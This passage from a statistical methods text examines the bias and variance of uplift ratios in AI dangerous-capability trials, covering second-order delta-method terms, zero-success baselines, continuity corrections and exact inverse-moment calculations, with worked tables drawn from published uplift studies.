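Many textbooks use "second-order delta method" for a different case, in which the first derivative is zero at the true value, so the linear term vanishes and the quadratic term determines the whole distribution of the estimate. For example, the derivative of p(1 − p) is 1 − 2p, which is zero when the true p is 50%. If q is the observed rate, the estimate q(1 − q) equals 0.25 − (q − 0.5)² exactly, so it can never exceed the true value of 0.25. The shortfall behaves like the square of a normal variable (a chi-square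 distribution with one degree of freedom, after scaling) and shrinks as 1/n. With 100 people it averages 0.0025. An uplift ratio never falls into this case, because its derivative with respect to x, 1/μY, is never zero. Its quadratic terms correct a linear approximation that remains the main part.

### The next terms in the variance

Taking the expansion one degree further shows what the variance formula omits. The expansion then has a linear part L = a − b, a quadratic part Q = b² − ab and a cubic part C = ab² − b³. The variance of L + Q + C is the sum of the variances of the three parts plus twice the covariance of each pair. The table gives every contribution that involves products of up to four errors, assuming that the errors a and b are independent and normally distributed.

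| Contribution | Errors multiplied together | Value, as a multiple of R² |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of L | 2 | cX² + cY² |
| Twice the covariance of L and Q | 3 | 0 |
| Variance of Q | 4 | cX²cY² + 2cY⁴ |
| Twice the covariance of L and C | 4 | 2cX²cY² + 6cY⁴ |

The values follow from two facts about a normal error: its odd powers average zero, and its fourth power averages three times the square of its variance. The variance of b² is thus 3cY⁴ − cY⁴ = 2cY⁴. The product of L and C is a²b² − 2ab³ + b⁴, which averages cX²cY² + 3cY⁴, and doubling gives the last row. The sum is

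variance of X/Y ≈ R²(cX² + cY² + 3cX²cY² + 8cY⁴).

A normally distributed denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the exact variance of the ratio infinite. The second-order variance is therefore only a formal result, but it still describes the ratio's spread well when the denominator's mean is many standard errors from zero.

The derivation needs the cubic terms of the expansion as well as the quadratic ones. Cubic terms are smaller than quadratic terms, but squaring the expansion multiplies them by the larger linear terms, and those products are the same size as the squared quadratic terms. Squaring the quadratic expansion alone gives cX²cY² + 2cY⁴ for the extra part, which includes only a quarter of the full cY⁴ term. The general formula that Bich quotes from the measurement guide includes both kinds of product. For each pair of inputs, it adds half the squared second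 derivative to a first derivative times a third derivative, then multiplies the sum by the two variances. Applied to x/y, it gives the same 3cX²cY² + 8cY⁴. For more complicated functions, *On Higher Order Corrections for Propagating Uncertainties* (Wang and Iyer, 2005) provides a program that finds the derivatives symbolically.

With 100 people per arm in the invented trial, cX² is 0.01 and cY² is 0.03. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.40. Squaring the quadratic expansion gives 0.41, and using the full set of terms gives 0.44.

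A simulation from fluorescence microscopy fits these extra terms. *Fluorescence Ratio Imaging* (van Kempen, van Vliet and Duin, 1995) divided one set of normally distributed values by another, both with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8, so each relative error was 0.2. For a single ratio of this kind, the usual formulas predict a mean of 1.04 and a variance of 0.08. The simulated mean was slightly higher than predicted, and the simulated variance was also higher. Adding the extra terms raises the predicted mean to about 1.045 and the predicted variance by 22%, to 0.098.

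### Skewness in success counts

Success counts are not normal, and the difference affects terms of the same size. When the baseline rate is below 50%, the count has a longer tail above its mean than below it. The average of b³ is then positive, and the covariance of L and Q, which was zero for normal errors, becomes minus that average. For a success rate p in the baseline arm, the average of b³ is

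(1 − p)(1 − 2p)/(np)² = cY⁴(1 − 2p)/(1 − p).

Subtracting twice this amount changes the coefficient of cY⁴ from 8 to (6 − 4p)/(1 − p). The new coefficient is about 6 when successes are rare, 6.7 at a baseline rate of 25%, and 8 at 50%, where the count is symmetric. At 90% it is 24, but cY⁴ is so small at that rate that the term rarely matters. Skewness in the model arm has no effect if the arms are independent, because a appears to at most the first power in the expansion and therefore to at most the second power in the variance.

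At low baseline rates, skewness reduces the extended standard error, from 0.44 to 0.43 with 100 people per arm, because the long tail consists of unusually high baseline results, where the curve 1/Y is nearly flat. Skewness also makes the shortcut of squaring the quadratic expansion even less accurate. When successes are rare, it cancels almost exactly the 2cY⁴ that the squared quadratic terms contribute. An analyst using the shortcut would therefore conclude that the usual formula needs hardly any correction for errors in the denominator, but the shortcut omits 6cY⁴, which comes entirely from linear terms multiplied by cubic ones.

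### How fast each error shrinks

Both cX² and cY² are proportional to 1/n, so the bias shrinks as 1/n and the standard error as 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of people cuts the bias to a quarter and halves the standard error. The table shows the results of the usual formulas for the invented trial at three sizes. Its last column compares the next variance terms, with skewness included, with the usual variance.

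| People per arm | Bias | Standard error | Bias as a share of the standard error | Next variance terms as a share of the usual variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.26 | 47% | 173% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 15% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.13 | 5% | 1.7% |

The next terms shrink as 1/n², so their share falls tenfold from row to row. *Measuring the accuracy of likelihood-free inference* (2021) gives a more cautious figure for the omitted part of the variance, 1/n^1.5, by multiplying the size of a linear term (1/√n) by the size of the remainder (1/n). Seshadri and Pal Majumder get the faster rate by counting which combinations of errors contribute. X and Y are averages over people, so a product of several errors expands into a sum over combinations of people. A combination averages zero unless everyone in it appears at least twice. In a product of three errors, the same person must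 therefore supply all three, which leaves n combinations out of n³. In a product of four, two people can supply two each, which leaves roughly n² out of n⁴. Both fractions are of order 1/n², so a complete correction must include the skewness term, which multiplies three errors, along with the terms that multiply four.

Cochran's textbook gives a bound on the bias that requires no expansion. Since X is the ratio times Y, μX equals the mean of the ratio times μY, plus the covariance of the ratio and Y, so the bias is minus this covariance divided by μY. The absolute value of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the absolute bias is at most cY times the standard error of the ratio. This bound holds exactly whenever the ratio has a finite mean and variance. If cY is 0.1, the bias is at most a tenth of a standard error, which an evaluator can usually ignore.

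The bias depends on the size of each separate denominator, so averaging many ratios with small denominators does not remove it. Suppose researchers run the ten-person trial ten times. If they average the ten ratios, the formulas give a standard error of 0.40 and a bias of still 0.60. If they combine the counts and divide once, the standard error is again 0.40 but the bias is 0.06. Van Kempen and colleagues found the same pattern in images of chromosomes, where averaging ratios across images improved the precision of the estimate but not its accuracy.

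### Why adding more terms may not help

In most uplift trials, some possible results make the full expansion diverge, so adding terms does not always improve the approximation. The series 1 − b + b² − … converges only if b lies strictly between −1 and 1. If everyone in the baseline arm succeeds, b is (1 − p)/p, which is at least 1 whenever p is 50% or less. Seshadri and Pal Majumder find the same threshold for rain gauges, because with equal weights the share of gauges that report follows the same distribution as a success rate. In the ten-person trial, the series diverges if five or more people in the baseline arm succeed, which happens 7.8% of the time. It also diverges if nobody in that arm succeeds.

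Seshadri and Pal Majumder show that a short expansion can be accurate even where the full series diverges. For equally weighted gauges whose readings are bounded and only locally correlated, the error of the usual variance formula shrinks as 1/n² at any fixed reporting rate, because the outcomes that cause the divergence become too rare to matter. They also find that a longer formula may be no more accurate if it includes only some of the terms of a given size, as the squared quadratic expansion does.

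Even a complete set of terms can make the approximation worse in a small trial. With ten people per arm, the next terms for success counts move the approximate mean from 2.6 to 3.02, further from the exact 2.45, and the standard error from 1.26 to 2.09, further from the exact 1.63 (again leaving out trials with no baseline successes). With 100 people per arm, they move the mean from 2.060 to 2.064, closer to the exact 2.065. The extra terms are therefore more useful as a check than as a correction. If they would change the variance by a few percent, the usual formula is probably adequate, but if they would more than double it, as they do with ten people per arm, neither version is reliable.

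## What do the formulas mean when the baseline can score zero?

The second-order formulas use only the true ratio, two relative standard errors and a correlation, so they give a finite mean and variance whenever the true baseline rate is above zero, even if the observed ratio has neither. Suppose that 25% of novices would complete a task with a model and 5% without it, and that a trial puts ten people in each arm. The true ratio is 5, and the formulas give a mean of 14.5 and a standard error of 7.4. But in 60% of such trials, nobody in the baseline arm succeeds and the observed ratio is undefined. In the other 40%, its exact mean is 2.2, less than half the true ratio.

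The course notes *Approximations for Mean and Variance of a Ratio* start with a requirement meant to exclude such cases. The denominator must either have no probability of being exactly zero, if it is discrete, or never fall below zero. A count of successes fails the first condition, since any arm can have no successes unless success is certain. The second condition is too weak. An exponentially distributed waiting time is never negative, but values just above zero are common enough to make the average of its reciprocal infinite.

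### If the baseline estimate is normal

Analysts often treat an estimated rate as normally distributed. A normal variable is almost never exactly zero, but it can come arbitrarily close. Let f(0) be the height of the baseline's probability density at zero. Values of Y between a tiny number δ and a small number h then contribute about

∫ f(0)/y dy = f(0) · ln(h/δ)

to the average of 1/Y. As δ shrinks towards zero, the logarithm grows without limit. Each band of values ten times closer to zero adds the same amount as the band before, because Y is ten times less likely to land there but 1/Y is ten times larger. In the invented trial with true rates of 50% and 25% and ten people per arm, every such band adds about 0.63 to the average ratio. Values just below zero subtract an infinite amount in the same way, so the mean is undefined, and without a mean there is no variance.

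A more precise baseline lowers f(0) but never makes it zero. If cY is 0.1, each band adds only about 2 × 10⁻²¹ times the true ratio. The mean still doesn't exist, but no feasible simulation would reveal this. In a post to a statistics mailing list, *Standard error of a ratio of two random variables*, Feiveson (2009) points out that a long enough simulation would produce arbitrarily high standard errors, but that the approximation works in practice if the denominator's variance is much smaller than its mean. The denominator's relative standard error is a safer measure than that comparison because it doesn't depend on the units.

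The ratio of two jointly normal variables can have a distribution that looks ordinary over most of its range, but its tails are always Cauchy tails. (The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean.) Cedilnik, Košmelj and Blejec (2004), in *The Distribution of the Ratio of Jointly Normal Variables*, write the density as a Cauchy density multiplied by a second factor. This factor approaches the same positive constant in both tails, so they remain Cauchy tails however small the constant is. Near the centre, the shape varies a great deal. Drawing on work by Hinkley from 1969 and by others, Yang and Gui (2023), in *An introduction on the multivariate normal-ratio distribution*, describe densities with one peak or two, symmetric or lopsided, and sometimes close to normal around the peak.

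Marsaglia (2006), in *Ratios of Normal Variables*, shows that any ratio of jointly normal variables has, after a shift and a change of scale, the same distribution as (a + x)/(b + y), where x and y are independent standard normal variables. The two numbers a and b therefore determine which of these shapes the distribution takes. When the arms are independent, a is 1/cX and b is 1/cY. Hinkley had objected that the general ratio has five parameters and this form only four (a, b, the shift and the scale), but he published a correction in 1970.

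The density has two peaks whenever a exceeds about 2.26, and for some smaller values of a when b is small. The second peak is usually irrelevant. For example, its height is about 4 × 10⁻⁵³ when a = 3 and b = 15. With ten people per arm, however, the normal model makes 3.5% of ratios negative, although a ratio of two success rates can't be negative.

Marsaglia also gives a practical rule that the ratio is approximately normal if a is below 2.256 and b is above 4. For independent arms, this means a cX above 0.44 and a cY below 0.25. The rule requires an imprecise numerator because numerator errors pass through to the ratio without changing shape, so the ratio is nearly normal when they dominate. The three core tasks in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial meet the condition on a, which is about 2.05, but not the one on b, which is 2.3.

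A 2013 existence theorem gives a more general result. *Novel computational approaches for ratio distributions with an application to Hake's ratio* (2024) cites it to explain why a measure of learning gains looks normal despite having no moments. The theorem applies to independent normal X and Y with positive means, provided that cX² + cY² ≤ λ² for some λ ≤ 1. For any tolerance, there is then a cY small enough that the ratio's cumulative probabilities match, to within that tolerance, those of a normal distribution with mean R and the usual delta-method variance. This holds within 1/λ standard errors of R.

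The theorem does not cover the tails or specify how small cY must be in a given trial. If Y is almost never negative, the probability that X/Y is below t is nearly the probability that X − tY is below zero, which is simple to calculate because X − tY is normal. For the invented trial with 100 people per arm, the formulas give a standard error of 0.4 around the true ratio of 2.

| Uplift ratio | Chance under the delta method's normal curve | Chance if X and Y are normal |
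|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Below 1.6 | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| Above 2.4 | 15.9% | 19.3% |
| Above 2.8 | 2.3% | 6.4% |

Within one standard error, the normal curve's cumulative probabilities are off by less than four percentage points. Ratios above 2.8 are almost three times as common as the curve implies, and very low ratios are much rarer.

### If the baseline is a count of successes

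With n people in the baseline arm, the observed baseline rate is either exactly zero or at least 1/n. The ratio therefore cannot exceed n when it exists, and the infinite tails are a product of the normal model. The success count is zero with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true rate. For ten people with a true rate of 5%, who produce half a success on average, this is far more likely than the normal model implies. For the two larger arms in the table below, it is less likely than the model implies.

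| Baseline arm | cY | Chance of zero or less, normal model | Actual chance of no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, true rate 5% | 1.38 | 23% | 60% |
| 10 people, true rate 25% | 0.55 | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| 76 people, true rate 6.6% | 0.43 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 100 people, true rate 25% | 0.17 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

The third row uses the observed rate for the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, 5 out of 76, as the true rate. At low rates, the chance of no successes is close to e^(−np), so it depends mainly on np, the expected number of successes. An arm of 1,000 people with a true rate of 0.25% and an arm of ten people with a true rate of 25% both have an expected 2.5 successes. The chance of no successes is 8% in the larger arm and slightly lower in the smaller one.

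If a trial can end in division by zero, its ratio has no mean or variance across all repetitions. An evaluator who reports either must therefore be describing something else. It could be the mean and spread among trials with at least one baseline success, or across all trials after adding a small constant, often one half, to the counts (a continuity correction). It could also be the normal distribution that the ratio approaches as the trial grows. Except in its last two rows, the table gives exact values for the invented trial with ten people per arm and a true ratio of 2.

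| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Only trials with a baseline success | 2.45 | 1.63 |
| All trials, adding 1 to each success count | 2.09 | 1.31 |
| All trials, adding 0.5 | 2.57 | 2.44 |
| All trials, adding 0.1 | 5.09 | 11.9 |
| Limiting normal distribution, scaled to ten people | 2 | 1.26 |
| Second-order formulas | 2.60 | 1.26 |

The delta method's variance is the variance of the limiting normal distribution. It describes where most ratios fall in large trials, even if the ratio itself has no mean or variance. As n grows, the chance of a zero baseline approaches zero, so the limit is the same whether an analyst drops zero-baseline trials or assigns them a ratio of a million. With ten people per arm, that choice matters a great deal, as the last column shows, and 1.26 is a large-sample figure applied to a small trial.

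The corrected mean, R(1 + cY²), goes beyond the limiting distribution, whose centre is simply R. It approximates the mean among trials with a baseline success. Adding a constant k to both success counts changes the mean by roughly

R · k · (1/mX − 1/mY),

where mX and mY are the expected successes in the two arms. This shift shrinks as 1/n, just like the bias correction, so it does not become negligible beside it in larger trials. With 100 people per arm, adding one half lowers the mean from 2.065 to 2.04, and adding one lowers it to 2.02. An analyst who adds a constant and then also subtracts the usual bias term will overcorrect.

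The conditional mean has its own bias, which explains the 2.2 in the example with a 5% baseline. When at least one of ten people succeeds, the observed rate is at least 10%, twice the true rate. Discarding the trials without a success leaves only those that overestimated the baseline, so the remaining ratios are too low on average. The formula corrects for ratios that are too high on average, so its correction has the wrong sign when the outcome is rare enough.

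Marsaglia handles the normal model similarly, by assuming that the denominator never falls more than four standard errors below its mean. If b is above 4, this cut-off lies above zero and all the moments exist. When cY is 0.2, Marsaglia's formula puts the mean 4.6% above the true ratio, compared with 4% from the second-order formula. The method would fail for the core tasks in the laboratory trial, where b is 2.3, because the cut-off would be below zero.

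### Adding a constant to the counts

Adding a constant changes the result most in the trials where it seems necessary. The table below shows the effect of adding the same number to both the successes and the failures in each arm. The first trial has five successes out of ten with the model and none out of ten without it. The second uses the reconstructed counts for the gene-fragment task in Zhang and colleagues' study, except that the one person who passed without a model is counted as a failure. In the last, nobody succeeds in either arm, and the arms have seven and three people, the same sizes as in Anthropic's 2026 chemistry trial.

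| Constant | 5 of 10 against 0 of 10 | 7 of 9 against 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 against 0 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.8 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 10.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 48 | 0.44 |

In the first two trials, the choice of constant alone changes the uplift ratio more than eightfold. An "11-fold uplift" therefore mostly reflects the analyst's choice of one half as the constant. The problem is worse in the last column, where nobody succeeded in either arm, yet the model appears to halve the success rate only because the group sizes are unequal.

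The ratio also depends on whether analysts add the constant to every trial or only to those with a zero. With five model successes out of ten, correcting only the trials with a zero gives ratios of 11, 5 and 2.5 for zero, one and two baseline successes. Correcting every trial gives 11, 3.7 and 2.2. Analysts should therefore choose the constant and the rule before they see the counts.

Some constants do have a statistical justification. If an analyst adds one success to the baseline arm alone and estimates the ratio as

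(x/nX) · (nY + 1)/(y + 1),

where x and y are the observed successes in arms of nX and nY people, the average over all trials is exactly R(1 − (1 − p)^(nY + 1)). In the invented trial this is 1.92, close to the true ratio of 2 and much closer than the uncorrected 2.45. With a 5% baseline and ten people it is only 43% of the true ratio. The correction works well on average when zeros are uncommon. It does not make the estimate from any one trial with a zero baseline reliable.

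The same problem occurs in regression models, where it is called separation. If nobody in one condition succeeds, the fit of a logistic regression can keep improving as the estimated effect moves towards infinity. Zhang and colleagues planned for this when they compared yes-or-no features of participants' written responses. If their preferred models failed, they could use a regression with a penalty on large effects and a guard against separation. A penalty keeps the estimate finite, much as an added constant does, and the estimate similarly depends partly on the penalty's strength.

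### Reporting a baseline with no successes

In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, where no plan was free of critical errors, the company calculated the ratio from average grades instead of success rates. This kept the denominator well away from zero, but it meant the ratio compared how good people's flawed plans were rather than whether they could produce a workable one.

In the Los Alamos pilot, one of five people completed the laboratory procedure on the first attempt without the model, and three of five did so with it. One more failure in the baseline group would have made the baseline zero. If the true baseline rate was 20%, a group of five would have no successes about a third of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues report counts and percentages but not the ratio, which would be 3. The baseline total after a second attempt is unclear, because the paper describes one further success,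 which would make two, but gives the total as three. The model group had four successes, so the ratio is 2 or 1.33 depending on which baseline total is right.

They prefer tasks that almost nobody completes without AI, so baseline scores of zero would be routine. If the true baseline rate is 5%, a group of five will have no successes 77% of the time, which leaves no ratio to report even if the trial shows that the model helps.

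Amazon's study of a pre-release model, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), measured uplift as a difference in average scores rather than a ratio, so a baseline average of zero would have caused no difficulty. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. To count as material uplift, the difference had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both when people used the model to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to improve an existing one. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

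A fixed difference, though, can miss large relative increases near the bottom of the scale. On a scale from 0% to 100%, the required increase is ten points. In the biological domain, the lowest of the experts' average estimates that a model-assisted plan would cause mass casualties was 2.6%. Even with a baseline of zero, the increase on that measure would have been less than ten points. A rise from 0.2% to 2.6% would therefore fall short of the required increase, even though it is thirteenfold.

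When the baseline has no successes on a pass-or-fail evaluation, the counts are the most informative result to publish. Five successes out of ten against none out of ten is a difference of 50 percentage points, and Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided P value of 0.016 without dividing by the baseline score. The score intervals that Hong and colleagues used also still work, but they give the ratio a lower limit and no upper limit.

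## How many baseline successes are needed before the formulas are accurate?

An arm of n people has only n + 1 possible success counts, so a spreadsheet can calculate the exact mean and standard deviation of an uplift ratio for comparison with the second-order formulas. The formula for the mean is close once there are about 20 expected successes in the baseline arm. The formula for the standard deviation is within roughly 5% of the true value once there are about 50, but gives about half the true value when there are five.

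### Summing over every possible count

Let K be the number of baseline successes among n people whose true success rate is p. The observed rate is K/n, so the true rate divided by the observed rate is np/K. If the two arms are independent, this factor accounts for the whole effect of baseline error on the uplift ratio. For example, if the observed baseline rate is half the true rate, the factor is 2 and the uplift ratio doubles. The formulas in *Approximations for Mean and Variance of a Ratio* predict that the factor has a mean of 1 + cY² and a standard deviation of cY.

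We calculate the exact mean, m₁, by multiplying np/k by the probability of k successes, adding up the products from k = 1 to n, and dividing the total by the probability of at least one success. Replacing np/k with (np/k)² gives the mean square, m₂, and the exact variance is m₂ − m₁². The calculation leaves out k = 0, where the ratio is undefined.

The table works through the baseline arm of the invented trial, with ten people and a true rate of 25%.

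| Baseline successes (k) | Probability | Factor (2.5/k) | Probability × factor | Probability × factor² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.188 | 2.50 | 0.469 | 1.173 |
| 2 | 0.282 | 1.25 | 0.352 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.83 | 0.209 | 0.174 |
| 4 | 0.146 | 0.63 | 0.091 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.50 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.020 | 0.25 to 0.42 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.944 | | 1.158 | 1.862 |

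Dividing the last two totals by 0.944 gives a mean of m₁ = 1.227 and a mean square of m₂ = 1.973. The variance is therefore about 0.467, and the standard deviation is 0.68. The formulas give a mean of 1.30 and a standard deviation of 0.55, so they overstate the bias (30% against 23%) and understate the spread. The outcome k = 1 accounts for 63% of the mean square, although it happens in fewer than one trial in five.

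The mean of the uplift ratio is R times the mean of the factor. The ratio's exact variance is R²[(1 + cX²)m₂ − m₁²], which includes the model arm's error. For the whole invented trial, these formulas give the mean of 2.45 and the standard deviation of 1.63 already quoted for ten people per arm.

Statisticians call the averages of 1/K and 1/K² inverse moments. Audenaert (2008), in *Inverse moments of univariate discrete distributions via the Poisson expansion*, traces the subject to a 1945 paper by Stephan, which cites earlier work by Bohlmann, who expanded 1/x in a Taylor series and averaged each term, as the delta method does. Grab and Savage later published tables of the first inverse moment. Much of this literature is about approximations because the exact sums are tedious to compute by hand for a large arm. With a computer, there is little reason to approximate a ratio of two independent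 success counts.

### From 2.5 to 50 expected successes

The next table repeats the calculation for larger arms, keeping the true baseline rate at 25%.

| Expected baseline successes | People in the arm | Exact mean | Formula mean | Exact standard deviation | Formula standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10 | 1.227 | 1.300 | 0.683 | 0.548 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.220 | 1.150 | 0.738 | 0.387 |
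| 10 | 40 | 1.094 | 1.075 | 0.396 | 0.274 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.041 | 1.038 | 0.224 | 0.194 |
| 50 | 200 | 1.016 | 1.015 | 0.129 | 0.122 |

The formula's mean is too high in the first row and too low in all the others because the formula makes two errors with opposite effects. It drops the higher terms of the expansion, which would mostly raise the mean, and it ignores the exclusion of trials with no baseline successes, which lowers the mean. The exclusion matters more in very small arms. With 12 people the two errors happen to nearly cancel, and the formula gives a mean of 1.25 where the exact value is 1.26. But the formula's standard deviation is 0.50 where the exact value is 0.75, so a correct mean is no evidence that the variance is correct.

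Doubling the arm from 10 people to 20 increases the standard deviation slightly, from 0.68 to 0.74, while the formula predicts a fall of almost a third. The increase occurs because the factor's maximum, np, which it reaches when exactly one person succeeds, rises from 2.5 to 5. Exactly one success among 20 people has a probability of only 2%, but it accounts for more than half of the variance. For the uplift ratio in the invented trial, the exact standard deviation is 1.63 with 10 people per arm and 1.61 with 20, while the formula gives 1.26 and 0.89.

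The formula describes ordinary errors better. With twenty people, the factor lies within one formula standard deviation of 1 in 74% of the trials that have a ratio, compared with 68% for a normal distribution. The formula doesn't account for the occasional trial with one or two baseline successes and an enormous ratio. Those trials matter because a very large uplift is the kind of result that would prompt a developer to act.

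The formulas are slightly less accurate when successes are rare. When p is very small, K follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of successes. With 10 expected successes, the exact mean is 1.13 and the exact standard deviation is 0.50, while the formulas give 1.10 and 0.32. With 50, the formula's standard deviation is 6% too low, roughly the same as at a 25% baseline.

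### Why the variance formula fails first

Žnidarič, in *Asymptotic expansion for inverse moments of binomial and Poisson distributions*, derives the terms that follow the usual ones. Write q for 1 − p. Combining the expansions for 1/K and 1/K² gives

bias of the factor = (q/np) × [1 + (1 + q)/np + …]

variance of the factor = (q/np) × [1 + (2 + 4q)/np + …].

In both lines, q/np is cY², the delta method's answer, and the brackets show what it omits. At a 25% baseline, the next term adds 1.75/np to the bias bracket and 5/np to the variance bracket. With 50 expected successes, these terms increase the bias by 3.5% and the variance by 10%. The exact increases are 3.7% and 11%, so at that size one extra term accounts for nearly all of what the delta method omits.

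The difference matters even more than the factor of three suggests, because the bias is only a small part of the mean. At ten expected successes, a 25% error in the bias shifts the mean by only 2%, but the exact variance is more than double the formula's value.

Adding terms to Žnidarič's series does not make it accurate for the smallest trials. With 2.5 expected successes, the first five corrections to the mean are 0.30, 0.21, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.53, and later ones keep growing. This kind of series can also break down abruptly. Audenaert shows that, for an arm of 100, the first 100 terms of an expansion by Rempala are extremely accurate when p is above 0.54 and useless when it is below 0.51.

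Audenaert's own method starts from the Poisson distribution with the same mean and then corrects for the finite size of the arm. It stays accurate where the others fail. For ten people at 25%, its first two terms give a mean factor of 1.233, compared with the exact value of 1.227. The method is useful for showing how the answer depends on n and p, though for any one trial the exact sum is just as easy to compute.

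### What this means for the laboratory trial

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, a single baseline arm of 76 people covers most of this range. The table treats each observed baseline rate as the true one. Its standard deviations are for the baseline factor alone and exclude the model arm's error.

| Task | Baseline successes | Bias, formula (cY²) | Bias, exact | Standard deviation, formula | Standard deviation, exact |
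|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 59 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Cell culture | 42 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 | 5.8% | 6.8% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Virus production | 9 | 9.8% | 12.9% | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| RNA quantification | 5 | 18.7% | 27.1% | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 18.7% | 27.1% | 0.43 | 0.84 |

For micropipetting and cell culture, the formulas are accurate enough for almost any purpose. For molecular cloning, the formula's standard deviation is about a fifth too low, and for the two outcomes with five baseline successes it is about half the exact value. It is still too low when the model arm's error is included. For the three core tasks, the formula gives the uplift ratio a standard deviation of 0.51, but the exact value is 0.89.

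Calculating these values exactly removes the error of the Taylor approximation, but the values still depend on the true baseline rate for RNA quantification, which is unknown. Five observed successes are compatible with quite different expected numbers. If the expected number were nine, an arm of this size would produce five or fewer successes about 10% of the time. The bias would then be 13% instead of 27%, and the standard deviation 0.51 instead of 0.84.

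A more lenient outcome raises the counts, though not by much in this trial. Hong and colleagues had preregistered a milestone for each task. In RNA quantification, the milestone was a correct standard curve, even if the final concentration was wrong. Seven people in the baseline arm reached it, compared with the five who completed the task, which lowers the approximate bias from 19% to 13%. In molecular cloning, using the milestone raises the baseline count from 14 to 18 and lowers the approximate bias from 5.8% to 4.2%.

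### Cochran's rule of thumb

Survey statisticians have long wanted the denominator's relative standard error, cY, to be below 0.1. According to Ratsimalahelo (2024), in *Re examining confidence intervals for ratios of parameters*, Cochran showed that the bias of a ratio is then small relative to its standard error. This follows from the earlier bound, that the bias is at most cY standard errors. Ratsimalahelo also points out that cY is the inverse of the t-statistic for a normally distributed denominator, so Cochran's condition requires a baseline rate more than ten standard errors above zero. *Contributed Paper Session (CPS)*, a volume of conference papers, uses a related convention and treats a bias of at most 0.10 standard deviations as negligible.

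For a success rate, a cY of 0.1 requires 100(1 − p) expected successes. That is 75 at a baseline rate of 25% and close to 100 when successes are rare. Of the six outcomes in the laboratory trial, only micropipetting meets the condition, with a cY of 0.06. Cell culture narrowly misses it, with a cY of 0.103.

Cochran's condition addresses bias, but it also keeps the variance formula reasonably accurate. At a cY of 0.1, the formula understates the standard deviation by about 3%, both at a 25% baseline and at very low rates. Evaluators who can tolerate an error of 5% or 6% could accept about 50 expected successes.

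Random error can be much larger than bias even when the condition fails. For RNA quantification, where cY is 0.43, the exact bias is a little over a quarter of the uplift ratio's exact standard deviation. The formulas' more serious fault here is that they understate the standard deviation.

The bound itself is trustworthy only when trials without baseline successes are unlikely, because discarding them changes the average of the denominator. In the earlier example with a 5% baseline and ten people per arm, the average ratio of 2.2 is two standard deviations below the true ratio of 5, although the bound allows at most cY = 1.38 standard deviations.

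### Published simulations

Most published tests of these formulas come from surveys, where each sampled unit supplies both a numerator and a denominator. *On a new estimator for the variance of the ratio estimator*, published by Statistics Canada, used eleven populations of 10 to 49 units, most from standard textbooks. The study used every possible sample of 4 to 14 units, or a million random samples when more than a million were possible.

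The bias of the ratio stayed within ±4%, even with samples of four. The usual variance estimate was generally too low, and in one population of 20 units it was more than 60% below the true mean square error. (The mean square error is the variance plus the squared bias, and here it was mostly variance.) In the simulations, as in the exact sums, the variance formula fails before the mean formula does.

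The small bias does not imply that bias will also be small in uplift trials. In the population with the worst variance estimate, the numerator and denominator had a correlation of 0.97, which made the two bias terms nearly cancel. Two arms of separate people have no such correlation, so a ten-person baseline arm has a bias of 23%, even though its relative standard error of 0.55 is close to the denominator's 0.53 or so in a sample of four from that population.

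The same study tested variance estimates with further terms of the expansion. The better of two new estimates was more accurate than the usual one except in samples of four or six units from three of the populations with highly variable denominators. Its average error stayed below 7% in samples of at least ten units. Extra terms can therefore help in small samples, but they are least dependable in the cases where the usual formula is worst.

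David and Sukhatme (1974), in *On the bias and mean square error of the ratio estimator*, observed that the usual derivation requires every possible sample to meet a condition that is unlikely to hold except in special situations. They gave a justification for using the approximations anyway, and bounds on their error.

### Does subtracting the estimated bias help?

If the ratio is too high on average by a known proportion, subtracting that proportion seems an obvious improvement. Tin proposed such an estimator in 1965, and Ratsimalahelo derives the same one by a different route. For independent arms, it is

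corrected ratio = (X/Y) × (1 − ĉY²),

where ĉY² is the estimate of cY² from the data. With k successes among n people in the baseline arm, ĉY² equals 1/k − 1/n. The correction removes the part of the bias that shrinks as 1/n and leaves a remainder that shrinks as 1/n².

In a small trial this estimator can produce absurd results. Suppose the model arm of the invented trial scores five out of ten.

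| Baseline successes out of 10 | Uncorrected ratio | Estimated bias (ĉY²) | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 90% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 40% | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 23% | 1.28 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 15% | 1.06 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 10% | 0.90 |

With one baseline success, the correction divides the ratio by the number of people in the arm, so in an arm of ten it turns a fivefold uplift into a halving. The corrected ratio also rises when the baseline improves from one success to two, although a better baseline should lower the measured uplift. With five model successes, the corrected ratio never exceeds 1.5, whatever the baseline result, although the true ratio is 2.

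The correction can subtract too much because the ratio and the estimate of its bias share the same error. When the baseline is low by chance, X/Y and ĉY² are both too large, and the correction subtracts their product. With ten people per arm, it subtracts 1.33 on average, about three times the actual bias of 0.45.

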